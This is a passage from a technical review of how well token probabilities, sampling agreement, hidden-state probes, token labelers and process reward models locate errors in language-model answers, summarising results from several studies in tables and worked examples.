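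Using the scores in training would change the model instead of only its final choice. Error spans could provide a simple reward for parts of a translation. One of the WMT annotation schemes generally deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and a training program could apply each penalty to the tokens inside the span instead of the whole translation. If a span wrongly marked correct words, the model would become less likely to produce them, so the detectors' low precision matters more in training than in editing, where a person can ignore a bad flag.

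Some developers already tune translation systems on automatic scores for whole passages, for example as part of a reward model. Lavie and colleagues tested whether this makes the scores less trustworthy. They measured how well each metric's ranking of translation systems agreed with the human ranking, first on all systems and then only on those unlikely to have trained on a metric. Excluding the other systems improved agreement most visibly for variants of COMET, a metric trained on human ratings and a likely target for such tuning. Agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.68 for CollabPlus, which combines several metrics, and hardly changed for GPT-4.1 as a judge (0.85 and 0.84).

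This pattern suggests that tuning raised some systems' scores more than it improved their translations. The two sets of systems differ in other ways too, but a general difference in difficulty should have affected GPT-4.1 as well. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric that played a role in its training.

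## Do a language model's token probabilities show where it went wrong?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, which gives developers a local quality signal with almost no extra computation. In speech recognition, the most useful local confidence scores were word posteriors, which add up the probabilities of all the alternative transcriptions that contain a word. A token probability involves no such sum, which matters more in free text than in speech because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

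### How a token probability differs from a word posterior

The probability of a token is P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and the y's are the tokens of the answer. The counterpart of a word posterior would be the total probability of all complete answers with the same content at the matching place.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model's first token is "Paris" with probability 0.5, "The" with probability 0.3 or "It" with probability 0.2. If "The" always leads to "The capital is Paris" and "It" to "It is Paris", the model names Paris with probability 1, even though "Paris" has a probability of only 0.5 as the first token.

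A model can give a high probability to a wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake. Suppose it has to work out 17 × 24 + 12. It gives the correct product, 408, a probability of 0.7 and the wrong product, 418, a probability of 0.3, and the program samples 418. The model then adds 12 to 418 and gives 430 a probability of 0.99, although the correct answer is 420.

| Part of the answer | Correct? | Token probability | Share of all answers with the same content |
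|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" as the first word | yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "418" | no | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "430", after "418" | no | 0.99 | 0.3 |

The token probability is more useful here for finding where the solution first went wrong, because only "418" stands out, while the posterior is low for both numbers. The posterior is better for marking every wrong statement. Neither would help if the model had given "418" a probability of 0.95.

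Token probabilities can make a harmless word look far more doubtful than a mistake. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about soccer players who swap positions. A Llama model wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder", with a probability of 0.773 for "left", when the correct answer was "right midfielder". Later the model began its conclusion with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) were equally good openings. All three led to the same conclusion.

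Even when the answer is a single word, a token's probability is not the probability that a statement is true. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both models replied "heads" all ten times, with an average probability of at least 0.998. "Heads" is a valid reply, so this is not an error, but the number measures how predictable the reply was, not how likely a coin is to land heads.

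### Finding the first wrong step

Wen and colleagues tested how well such scores locate mistakes. In sets of 300 faulty solutions to mathematics and logic problems, they checked how often the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps scored as most uncertain. Picking 10% of the steps at random would include it about 10% of the time.

| Score for a step | Math: Llama | Math: Qwen | Math: Mistral | Logic: Llama | Logic: Qwen | Logic: Mistral |
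|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of its tokens | 15% | 16% | 10% | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Its least probable token | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Its token with the highest entropy | 20% | 23% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 20% | 31% | 21% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

The least probable token is a better guide to the first wrong step than the average in all six tests, just as the minimum beat the mean when speech researchers combined token scores into word scores. But it still finds that step only 15% to 27% of the time. Claim-conditioned probability, which is meant to exclude uncertainty about wording, does slightly better in most of the tests.

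Wen and colleagues' perturbation score measures how easily a small disturbance changes a token's probability. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The adversarial version of the method shifts all the embeddings slightly in a direction that lowers the total probability of the response, then recomputes the probability of each token. This takes one extra forward pass and one backward pass through the model. A token that depends on a shaky inference should lose more probability than one that merely has synonyms. In the soccer puzzle, random disturbances lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, but that of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248.

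Even with this score, a reader who checks the most doubtful 10% of the steps misses the first wrong step in more than half the solutions. Checking 20% finds it in between 50% and 59% of them, compared with between 28% and 50% when steps are ranked by their least probable token. All these solutions contained an error. If a rule flagged the most doubtful tenth of the steps in a correct solution, every flag would be a false alarm.

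### Finding the wrong token in a program

Program code allows a sharper test, because a researcher can insert an error at a known place and run the program to confirm that it fails. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. When such a model scores a finished program, each token's probability depends on the text on both sides, so later code can lower the probability of an earlier token. This can't happen in a left-to-right model, where a token's probability depends only on the text before it.

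Zhang and colleagues replaced tokens in correct programs with others of the same kind, for example "==" with "!=". The table shows results for programs with one wrong token. The gap is the average confidence of the right tokens minus that of the wrong ones.

| Model | Gap | Wrong token has the lowest confidence | Wrong token is among the five lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% |
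| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% |

Dream-7B has by far the widest gap but is the least likely to rank the error lowest. This can happen when a few correct tokens have very low confidence. Suppose a function has 60 tokens, and the one wrong token has a confidence of 0.35. Of the 59 right ones, 55 have a confidence of 0.98 and four have 0.2. The right tokens average 0.93, so the gap is 0.58, but the wrong token ranks only fifth from the bottom. A programmer who checked the least confident tokens first would look at four correct ones before reaching the error.

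Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak ranking to how the model is trained. Training scores only the model's guesses for masked tokens, so the model never learns to give a low probability to a wrong token that is already visible.

Confidence can still guide repairs if false alarms do little harm. When a correct token is masked by mistake, the model often restores it. One experiment took programs with one wrong token, masked every token with a confidence of 0.9 or less, and had Dream-7B fill in the masked tokens again. After one such step, 77.6% of the programs passed their tests. After four steps, the share had fallen to 73.2%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to correct tokens being overwritten.

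Inserted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, as they were in machine translation. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, looked for faulty tokens in patches that language models had written for Java bugs. They define the uncertainty U at a token as 1 minus the difference between the two highest probabilities. In the Paris example, U is 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8. If U is higher than at the previous token, the new token gets the score

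S(n) = U(n) × log(U(n) / U(n−1)) × αⁿ

where n is the position in the patch and α is a constant below 1 that favors earlier tokens.

On 154 real bugs, with α at 0.5, the highest-scoring token was faulty in 41% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, and one of the top three was faulty in 67% to 74%. On a set of simpler programming problems, the top token was faulty in as few as 23% of cases. These rates look much better than those of Wen and colleagues, but patches are short, and the ranking depends partly on a token's position. With α at 0.5, each further position halves the score, so a token ten places later needs about a thousand times the local score to rank equally.

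### Detecting that an answer is wrong

A score may help a program decide whether to accept an answer even if it cannot locate the wrong token. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 measures for this purpose, including token probability, entropy, disagreement among samples and the verdict of another language model. They used four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of short programming tasks. The best measure for each combination of model and task set had an ROC area between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single measure was best for every combination.

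They also averaged the lowest tenth of token confidences in each program. On HumanEval+, one of the two sets, programs that passed their tests scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than programs that failed, a difference of about half a standard deviation. For two bell-shaped distributions, this difference gives an ROC area of about 0.64, so the two groups overlap heavily.

On BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that involve many software libraries, the order reversed for two models, and the weakest tokens had higher average confidence in wrong programs than in right ones. The averages were 0.73 and 0.60 for CodeLlama, and 0.57 and 0.46 for QwenCoder. None of the 114 programs in which each model was most confident passed, although a random selection of that size would have included seven to nine that did. Confidence scores also varied about twice as much among wrong programs as among right ones. One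 possible explanation is that some of the wrong programs contained very predictable text, such as repetition or empty templates.

Recalibration could not fix the scores. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, the other set of short tasks, it lowered the average squared error of the confidences from 0.459 to 0.248. Because 46% of those programs were right, assigning 0.46 to every program gives the same error, 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248. The recalibrated scores therefore carried almost no information about individual programs beyond the overall pass rate.

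Local scores do better on short answers to questions. In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided answers into three groups by average token uncertainty, then split each group by how far the most uncertain region stood out from the answer's average.

| Average uncertainty | Wrong answers without a marked spike | Wrong answers with a marked spike |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 55% |
| Medium | 59% | 84% |
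| High | 85% | 90% |

In the first row, the answers with a spike also had slightly higher average uncertainty (0.090 against 0.064), but this is unlikely to explain why their error rate was more than twice as high. An answer can have low average uncertainty and still be risky because of a few uncertain tokens.

Their method, TRACE, turns this into a score for the whole answer. It gives a weight of 0.4 to an average of the token entropies that emphasizes early tokens, 0.4 to the highest entropy in any stretch of four tokens, and 0.2 to the total surprisal (the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities), partly adjusted for length. Its ROC area averaged 0.772 over four sets of questions, against 0.758 for the total log probability alone. A version with more features, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, reached 0.792. Across seven further models it averaged 0.817, compared with 0.764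 for the best other score for each model. The gain was smaller on one of the stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B, where the area rose from 0.819 to 0.844.

Part of the trained version's success comes from using the answer's length as a feature. Without it, the ROC area fell from 0.792 to 0.757. The area also varied with the type of mistake, from 0.927 for wrong numbers and arithmetic to 0.836 for wrong names and short phrases and 0.607 for unsupported factual claims. A model that has learned a common misconception can write it without any spike.

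Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, tried to catch such confident mistakes by also using hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes each token. Their global measure is low when a response's vectors all point in similar directions and high when they spread out. They combine the two as

uncertainty = (1 + S) × R

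where R is the average uncertainty of the most doubtful tokens and S is the spread of the hidden states, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average ROC area was 0.676, compared with 0.655 for the average log probability. With one Qwen model it reached 0.834 on trivia questions, but on long-form answers it was near or below chance for two of the three models.

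The formula limits how much the hidden states can help. The factor (1 + S) can at most double R, so an answer whose tokens are all nearly certain keeps a score near zero even if it is wrong. The product can therefore help flag only answers with some uncertainty about their tokens. Medina and colleagues found that adding S and R worked worse than multiplying them, with an average area of 0.621 for the sum.

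### Filtering long solutions

Local confidence can also help choose among many solutions to the same problem. A common method samples hundreds of solutions and takes a majority vote on the final answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, let only the most confident solutions vote and weight each vote by confidence. Their confidence at a position is

C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(j), summed over the k most probable tokens

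This score rises when the probability is concentrated on one token, because the others then have very low log probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The score does not depend on which token the program drew, so drawing an unlikely one does not lower it at that position.

Fu and colleagues average these values over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, then score a solution by its least confident 10% of windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics contests when answers are chosen by a vote over 512 solutions, and when the vote includes only the most confident tenth of them.

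| Model and contest | All 512 vote equally | Top tenth by weakest windows | Top tenth by final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

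DeepSeek-8B improves a lot, Qwen3-32B hardly changes, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, does better on one contest and worse on the other. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and both differences for GPT-OSS-120B are about that size. Strict filtering can fail when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with high confidence. Keeping 90% of the solutions avoids this but barely helped on these contests.

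The filter also depends on having many solutions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar test with 128 solutions per question. The local scores barely changed the majority vote, except when the filter kept only a tenth of the solutions. Filtering that heavily worked less well than it had for Fu and colleagues, and it left about 13 votes per question, compared with 51 in their study.

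Changes in uncertainty over the course of a solution also help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. *ERR+* (2026) reports that in correct mathematical solutions, the running average of token entropy falls sharply after an initial period of exploration, while in incorrect ones it stays higher. But entropy that stays high over thousands of tokens does not show which step is wrong. Neither does a low-confidence window of 2,048 tokens, which is longer than many complete solutions. Fu and colleagues associate low confidence with words such as "wait" and "however", which may also mark where a model begins to correct itself.

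### Rebuilding a set of alternatives

A language model's continuations can't share links the way paths in a word lattice do. Several methods therefore build a smaller set of alternatives, either at one position or from complete samples, and group those that mean the same thing.

Claim-conditioned probability, which Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, works at one position. It takes the most probable alternatives to a token and uses a separate model to judge whether each one would preserve the claim, contradict it or change the subject. The score is

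P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction))

Suppose an answer begins "The bridge opened in", and the probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for "1932", 0.3 for "March" and 0.2 for "1923". "March" begins another way of giving the date and doesn't contradict "1932", so the method leaves it out. The score for "1932" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. In the Paris example, the method also leaves out "The" and "It", so "Paris" gets a score of 1.

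Multiplying the scores of the tokens in a claim gives a score for the claim, so the method can locate errors. It needs no further answers from the language model, only the comparisons. Toney-Wails and Wails report results comparable to those of fact-checking with external sources. But the method still takes the earlier text as given, so it would not flag "430" after "418". This may partly explain its modest results on reasoning steps in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

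Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses complete answers. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m), summed over the meanings m

where p(m) is the share of the probability that goes to each meaning. If ten equally weighted samples all name Paris in different words, H is zero. If six name Paris and four name Lyon, H is 0.97 bits. This removes doubt about wording, but at the cost of several complete answers and many comparisons between them. It also describes the set of samples and not any particular answer, so the answers "Paris" and "Lyon" would get the same score. Semantic entropy can detect that a question is risky, but it does not locate an error. To use it on a long answer, a program would have to divide the answer into claims and test each one separately.

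Checking each part of an answer against the other samples gives local scores. If seven of ten samples support a claim, its estimated posterior probability is 0.7. With only ten samples, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.14. An alternative with a true probability of 0.05 would be missing from all ten samples 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Comparing samples also requires a way to tell when their content is equivalent. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, three measures of similarity between sampled programs had ROC areas of only 0.51 to 0.63. Correct programs can have very different code, and a single wrong operator can make a program fail even if it is otherwise identical to a correct one.

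### Agreement at each position

Diffusion language models allow something closer to a confusion network, because every sample has the same fixed positions. In *OSCAR*, Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) run eight copies of the generation process in parallel, each filling in the tokens in a different random order. At each position they compute the entropy of the eight resulting tokens, which is zero if all eight agree.

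With the LLaDA-8B model, the 20% of positions with the most disagreement contained 67.3% of the hallucinated positions. A trained detector found 47.8% at the same setting. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token output were hallucinated, the method would flag 200 tokens, including 67 of the hallucinated ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Running the copies together keeps the overhead fairly low. The whole procedure, including a correction step, takes 1.3 times as long as ordinary generation and uses 1.67 times as much memory.

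Some of the false alarms may come from comparing words at fixed positions, since an extra word in one copy shifts every word after it. The same-position rule that Ueffing and Ney tested in machine translation had this weakness too.

The copies can also agree on something false. Shah and colleagues found complete agreement at 9% to 20% of the hallucinated positions, so no threshold on disagreement can flag those positions. Kong and colleagues saw a similar failure when they judged the first token by a vote among sampled patches. With one DeepSeek model on real bugs, only 51% of the first tokens that passed the vote were right, because many samples began with the same mistake.

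Drawing more samples only partly solves this. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each of 378 tasks, roughly 45 to 90 tasks, depending on the model, still had no correct program. Lattices had the same limit, since they did not include words that the search had dropped.

### Regenerating from each point

Another method, which takes more computation, measures how much each token changes the chance of success. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for single tokens after which the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer drops. In the arithmetic example, where "418" had a probability of 0.3, about 70% of the continuations sampled just before it might reach the correct result, but only 2% of those sampled just after it. That drop would identify "418" as the token where the solution went wrong. A mistake with high probability causes hardly any drop, because most continuations sampled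 before it make the same mistake. If "418" had a probability of 0.95, at most about 7% of the continuations sampled before it could succeed, so the drop would be no more than five percentage points. The estimate needs a known answer and many continuations at each token. Sampling 20 continuations after each token of a 500-token solution would take 10,000 partial generations. Wen and colleagues call a related method, which regenerates from individual tokens to see where answers branch, prohibitively expensive.

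The table compares what these methods require and what they can locate.

| Method | Extra work | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | almost none | each token |
| Adversarial perturbation | one forward and one backward pass | each token |
| Claim-conditioned probability | comparisons of alternative tokens | each token or claim |
| Semantic entropy | several answers and comparisons of their meaning | the set of answers |
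| Agreement with other samples | several answers and a comparison for each part | each claim or sentence |
| Parallel diffusion copies | 1.3 times the time, including correction | each position |
| Regeneration from each token | many continuations per token | each token's effect on the result |

Some developers combine a score that takes little compute with a more careful check. *MedEvo* (2026), a method for training models on medical questions, divides a failed solution into steps and computes the mean and 90th percentile of the token entropy in each. It uses these values, and their rise over the preceding steps, only as hints about where the error might be. A separate auditor then examines the question, images and reasoning to find the first consequential error, and the model regenerates the solution from there.

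## Do trained error detectors work better, and do they hold up on new material?

A trained error detector learns to find new mistakes from examples of marked ones, as confidence models do in speech recognition. Developers build these detectors for language models in three main ways. The earlier arithmetic example shows how they differ. In that example, a model wrote 418 instead of 408 for 17 × 24, then added 12 to get 430.

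- A token labeler is a separate language model that takes the problem and the finished solution and gives every token an error score. It can mark "418" alone.
- A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the internal vectors a language model computes for each token. It can score "418" as soon as the model writes it.
- A process reward model gives each step of the solution one score. It can mark the step with the multiplication, but not the number.

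### A separate model that labels tokens

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a token labeler. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and four critic models listed the passages they considered wrong. Only 64% of these passages matched the solution's text exactly, because the critics often altered formulas or line breaks. Another model then looked up the original wording, which raised the share to 98%.

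Each token's label is a weighted average of the critics' verdicts, between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues chose the weights that brought this average closest to labels from stronger models on a small sample. OpenAI's o4-mini got a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30, QwQ-32B about 0.09, and a small DeepSeek model close to zero. The weighted labels agreed with the stronger models' labels with an F1 of 78, compared with 60 for a simple average.

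Wrong tokens are rare, so a detector could achieve a low training loss by giving every token a low score. The loss for a token therefore includes two weights:

L = −[u × a × log s + v × (1 − a) × log(1 − s)]

where a is the label, s is the detector's score, u is the share of tokens that are right and v is the share that are wrong. If 20 of 400 tokens are wrong, u is 0.95 and v is 0.05. The 20 wrong tokens then have a total weight of 19, and so do the 380 right ones. This weighting improved detection on all four mathematics tests, but it means the scores are not probabilities. With these weights, the loss is lowest when a token with a 5% chance of being wrong gets a score of 0.5.

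GPT-5 and o3 supplied the labels for the final test. The table shows results on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to Math-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | F1 for wrong tokens in faulty solutions | Tokens flagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.9 | 1.1% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 5.2% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 1.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 0.2% |
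| o4-mini | 71.4 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 82.0 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 0.3% |

The smallest detector outperforms QwQ-32B, a model about 50 times its size that helped label its training data. It is also much faster because it doesn't write out an analysis. The 8B detector's main advantage on this test is that it raises fewer false alarms. It flags about five tokens in a correct 400-token solution, while the smallest flags about 21. The last two rows compare o3 and GPT-5 with an average of their own labels, so a score in the 80s is about the highest this test can meaningfully measure.

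### New subjects, code and other generators

TokenHD-8B was trained only on mathematics, yet its F1 was 65.5 on graduate-level science questions, 65.9 on physics problems and 64.4 on financial questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote these solutions too. The detector did worse on code and on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Test material | Trained on mathematics by GPT-4o-mini | Trained on mathematics and code by both models |
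|---|---|---|
| Math-500, GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Math-500, Gemini | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Code-Elo, GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Code-Elo, Gemini | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite, GPT-4o-mini | 41.3 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite, Gemini | 27.6 | 56.8 |

Training on code solved most of the problem with code. Some of the gain may come from learning a different labeling standard, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced o3 as a labeler for the code tests and the instructions were different. Averaging the parameters of a mathematics detector and a code detector takes less compute than retraining, but it lowered F1 on Math-500 to 48.8.

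Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data hardly raised the score on Gemini's mathematics, so unfamiliar style cannot be the main reason that score is low. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to recognize, or they may take up fewer tokens. The share of wrong tokens affects F1 and can differ greatly between generators and collections. In the test data of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 6% of tokens are wrong in answers by a Mistral model and 59% in answers by the much smaller TinyLlama. A detector that finds 60% of wrong tokens and flags 5% of right ones would have an F1 of about 49 on the Mistral answers and 73 on the TinyLlama answers, although it works equally well on both.

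### Do the marks help correct a solution?

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to Math-500 problems and up to three attempts to correct each one.

| Hint | Corrected on first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Doubtful steps marked | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Doubtful tokens marked by TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
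| Errors marked using the GPT-5 and o3 labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

With token hints, GPT-4o-mini corrected 98% as many solutions as it did with the reference labels (the "oracle"), but the baseline reached 83%. Even when the reference labels showed it where the mistake was, it failed to correct four out of five solutions, so a better detector would barely have helped. The percentages all fit a test with 236 solutions. If that was the size, token hints led to 47 corrections and step hints to 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Token hints help most clearly on the first attempt.

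The detector helped more in choosing among ten new solutions to each of these problems. A majority vote picked a correct solution 25.8% of the time, and choosing the solution with the lowest average error score raised this to 31.8%. Comparing only the lowest token score in each solution raised it to 35.2%. The lowest score marks the token rated least suspicious, so this improvement does not depend on finding the error.

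### Probes that run while the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for invented names, dates and citations. Their simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector for a token in one of the model's last layers, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h, so the score costs almost nothing. A second version also trains small additions to the model's layers, called LoRA adapters. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so training includes a penalty for such changes.

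An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Sometimes only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually shifts from scoring every token in an entity to scoring only the most suspicious one. Training also gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the more numerous tokens outside them.

The table shows ROC areas for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' training data included LongFact and TriviaQA questions, but no questions from the other two sets.

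| Test material | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes did as well on medical answers as on the long answers they were trained for, while the uncertainty scores got worse. The mathematics result is more surprising because the probes had learned from invented entities. That test scored each solution by its most suspicious token, so it measured whether the probes could detect a wrong solution, not whether they could locate the error.

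Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained on long answers had an ROC area less than 0.05 below that of probes trained for short answers when both were tested on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers trailed by about 0.10 on long ones, regardless of how many training examples they had. A probe trained on one model's answers also worked on another's, usually with a loss of 0.02 to 0.04, provided the probe's original model processed the text. All probes did better on answers from smaller models than on those from larger ones.

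Even the best detectors make many errors. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe finds 72% of the invented entities in LongFact answers. If 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag about 145 of them along with 80 real ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop the model from answering short factual questions when the probe flagged any token. Substantially reducing invented answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones, which they consider impractical.

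### Why other probes fail on new data

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer between two datasets. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts that a model must base on supplied material. They then tested the detectors on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Each detector scores a whole response using internal data from a Llama-2 model.

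| Detector | ROC area on RAGTruth | ROC area on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA (a small neural network) | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP (attention and layer changes) | 0.732 | 0.516 |

Part of the success on RAGTruth came from recognizing which task a response belonged to. When the task was to turn structured data into text, 86% of the responses contained a hallucination, compared with about half for the other two tasks. Flagging every response to this task, and no others, gave an ROC area of 0.712, and a probe could identify the task perfectly from the model's internal state. Within single tasks, the linear probe's ROC area was only 0.64 to 0.69.

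Other collections contain even simpler clues. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods and found that four of six collections put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of those four, comparing word frequencies reached an ROC area of 0.98 without using any model's internal state. On freely generated answers from the HaluBench collection, two trained probes reached 0.91, while methods that don't use labels stayed near chance.

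On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This conflicts with *Grounding Probes* (2026), which reports 0.859 for a linear probe averaged over the RAGTruth tasks. The small sample may have contributed to the low scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and one of their probes had 49,164 features. Sample size cannot be the whole reason, though, because the same number of HaluBench answers was enough.

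Probes can also fail when the training examples are artificial. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a direction learned from matched pairs of true and false answers separated such pairs with an area under the curve of 0.943, but scored 0.477 on text a model had generated. Probes transfer better when the errors have a common cause. *HACK* (2025) studies hallucinations that occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge, and its probes lost less than 5% when the prompt style changed.

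Obeso and colleagues' labeling method probably helped their probes avoid shortcuts. True and invented entities occur in the same answer, so a probe cannot separate them by the type of task. Moving to medical answers was also a smaller change than moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD, because the long factual format and the labeling method stayed the same.

### Labeling the first wrong step

Process reward models score individual steps, so people labeling data for them must decide what counts as a wrong step. In the arithmetic example, 418 + 12 = 430 is correct addition based on a wrong number, so the step could reasonably be labeled right or wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this question in *ProcessBench* by asking only for the first wrong step. They collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark that step or confirm that there was none.

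A process reward model's predicted error is the first step it scores below a threshold. The test score is the harmonic mean of how often a detector finds the exact step in faulty solutions and how often it accepts correct ones, so a detector that accepts everything scores 0. Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, although F1 usually combines precision and recall.

Finding the first error is harder than judging steps one at a time, because the detector must also judge every earlier step correctly. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 correctly judged 94.1% of the steps in artificial logic problems but found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of solutions. If mistakes were independent, a detector with 94.1% accuracy per step would judge all of the first three steps correctly 83% of the time.

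Checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps, especially on hard problems. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of correctly answered solutions to the hardest Olympiad-level problems.

### Harder problems

The table shows F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school to Olympiad level, and on Hard2Verify, a harder benchmark. The first three rows are process reward models, and the last two are general models instructed to find the first error.

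| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | – |

Math-Shepherd's training labels came from sampled continuations, with a step counted as good if a model could often reach the correct final answer from it. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, and that a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM800K detector learned from human labels on MATH problems, and its score fell much less on the Olympiad sets. Skywork's score may have fallen partly because Zheng and colleagues chose its threshold on GSM8K.

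Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of them proofs, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a strong process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5 scored 69.7. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, which corresponds to accepting about 98% of the correct solutions and finding the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones. Weak detectors generally marked nearly every step as correct.

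The problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the standard of proof all changed at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to difficulty alone. The model that wrote the solutions clearly matters, since GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught Claude's mistakes most easily, and Claude had by far the fewest fully correct solutions. TokenHD's results on Gemini and the probes' results on larger models follow the same pattern. So a detector tested on weak models' mistakes will probably look better than it would on a stronger model's.

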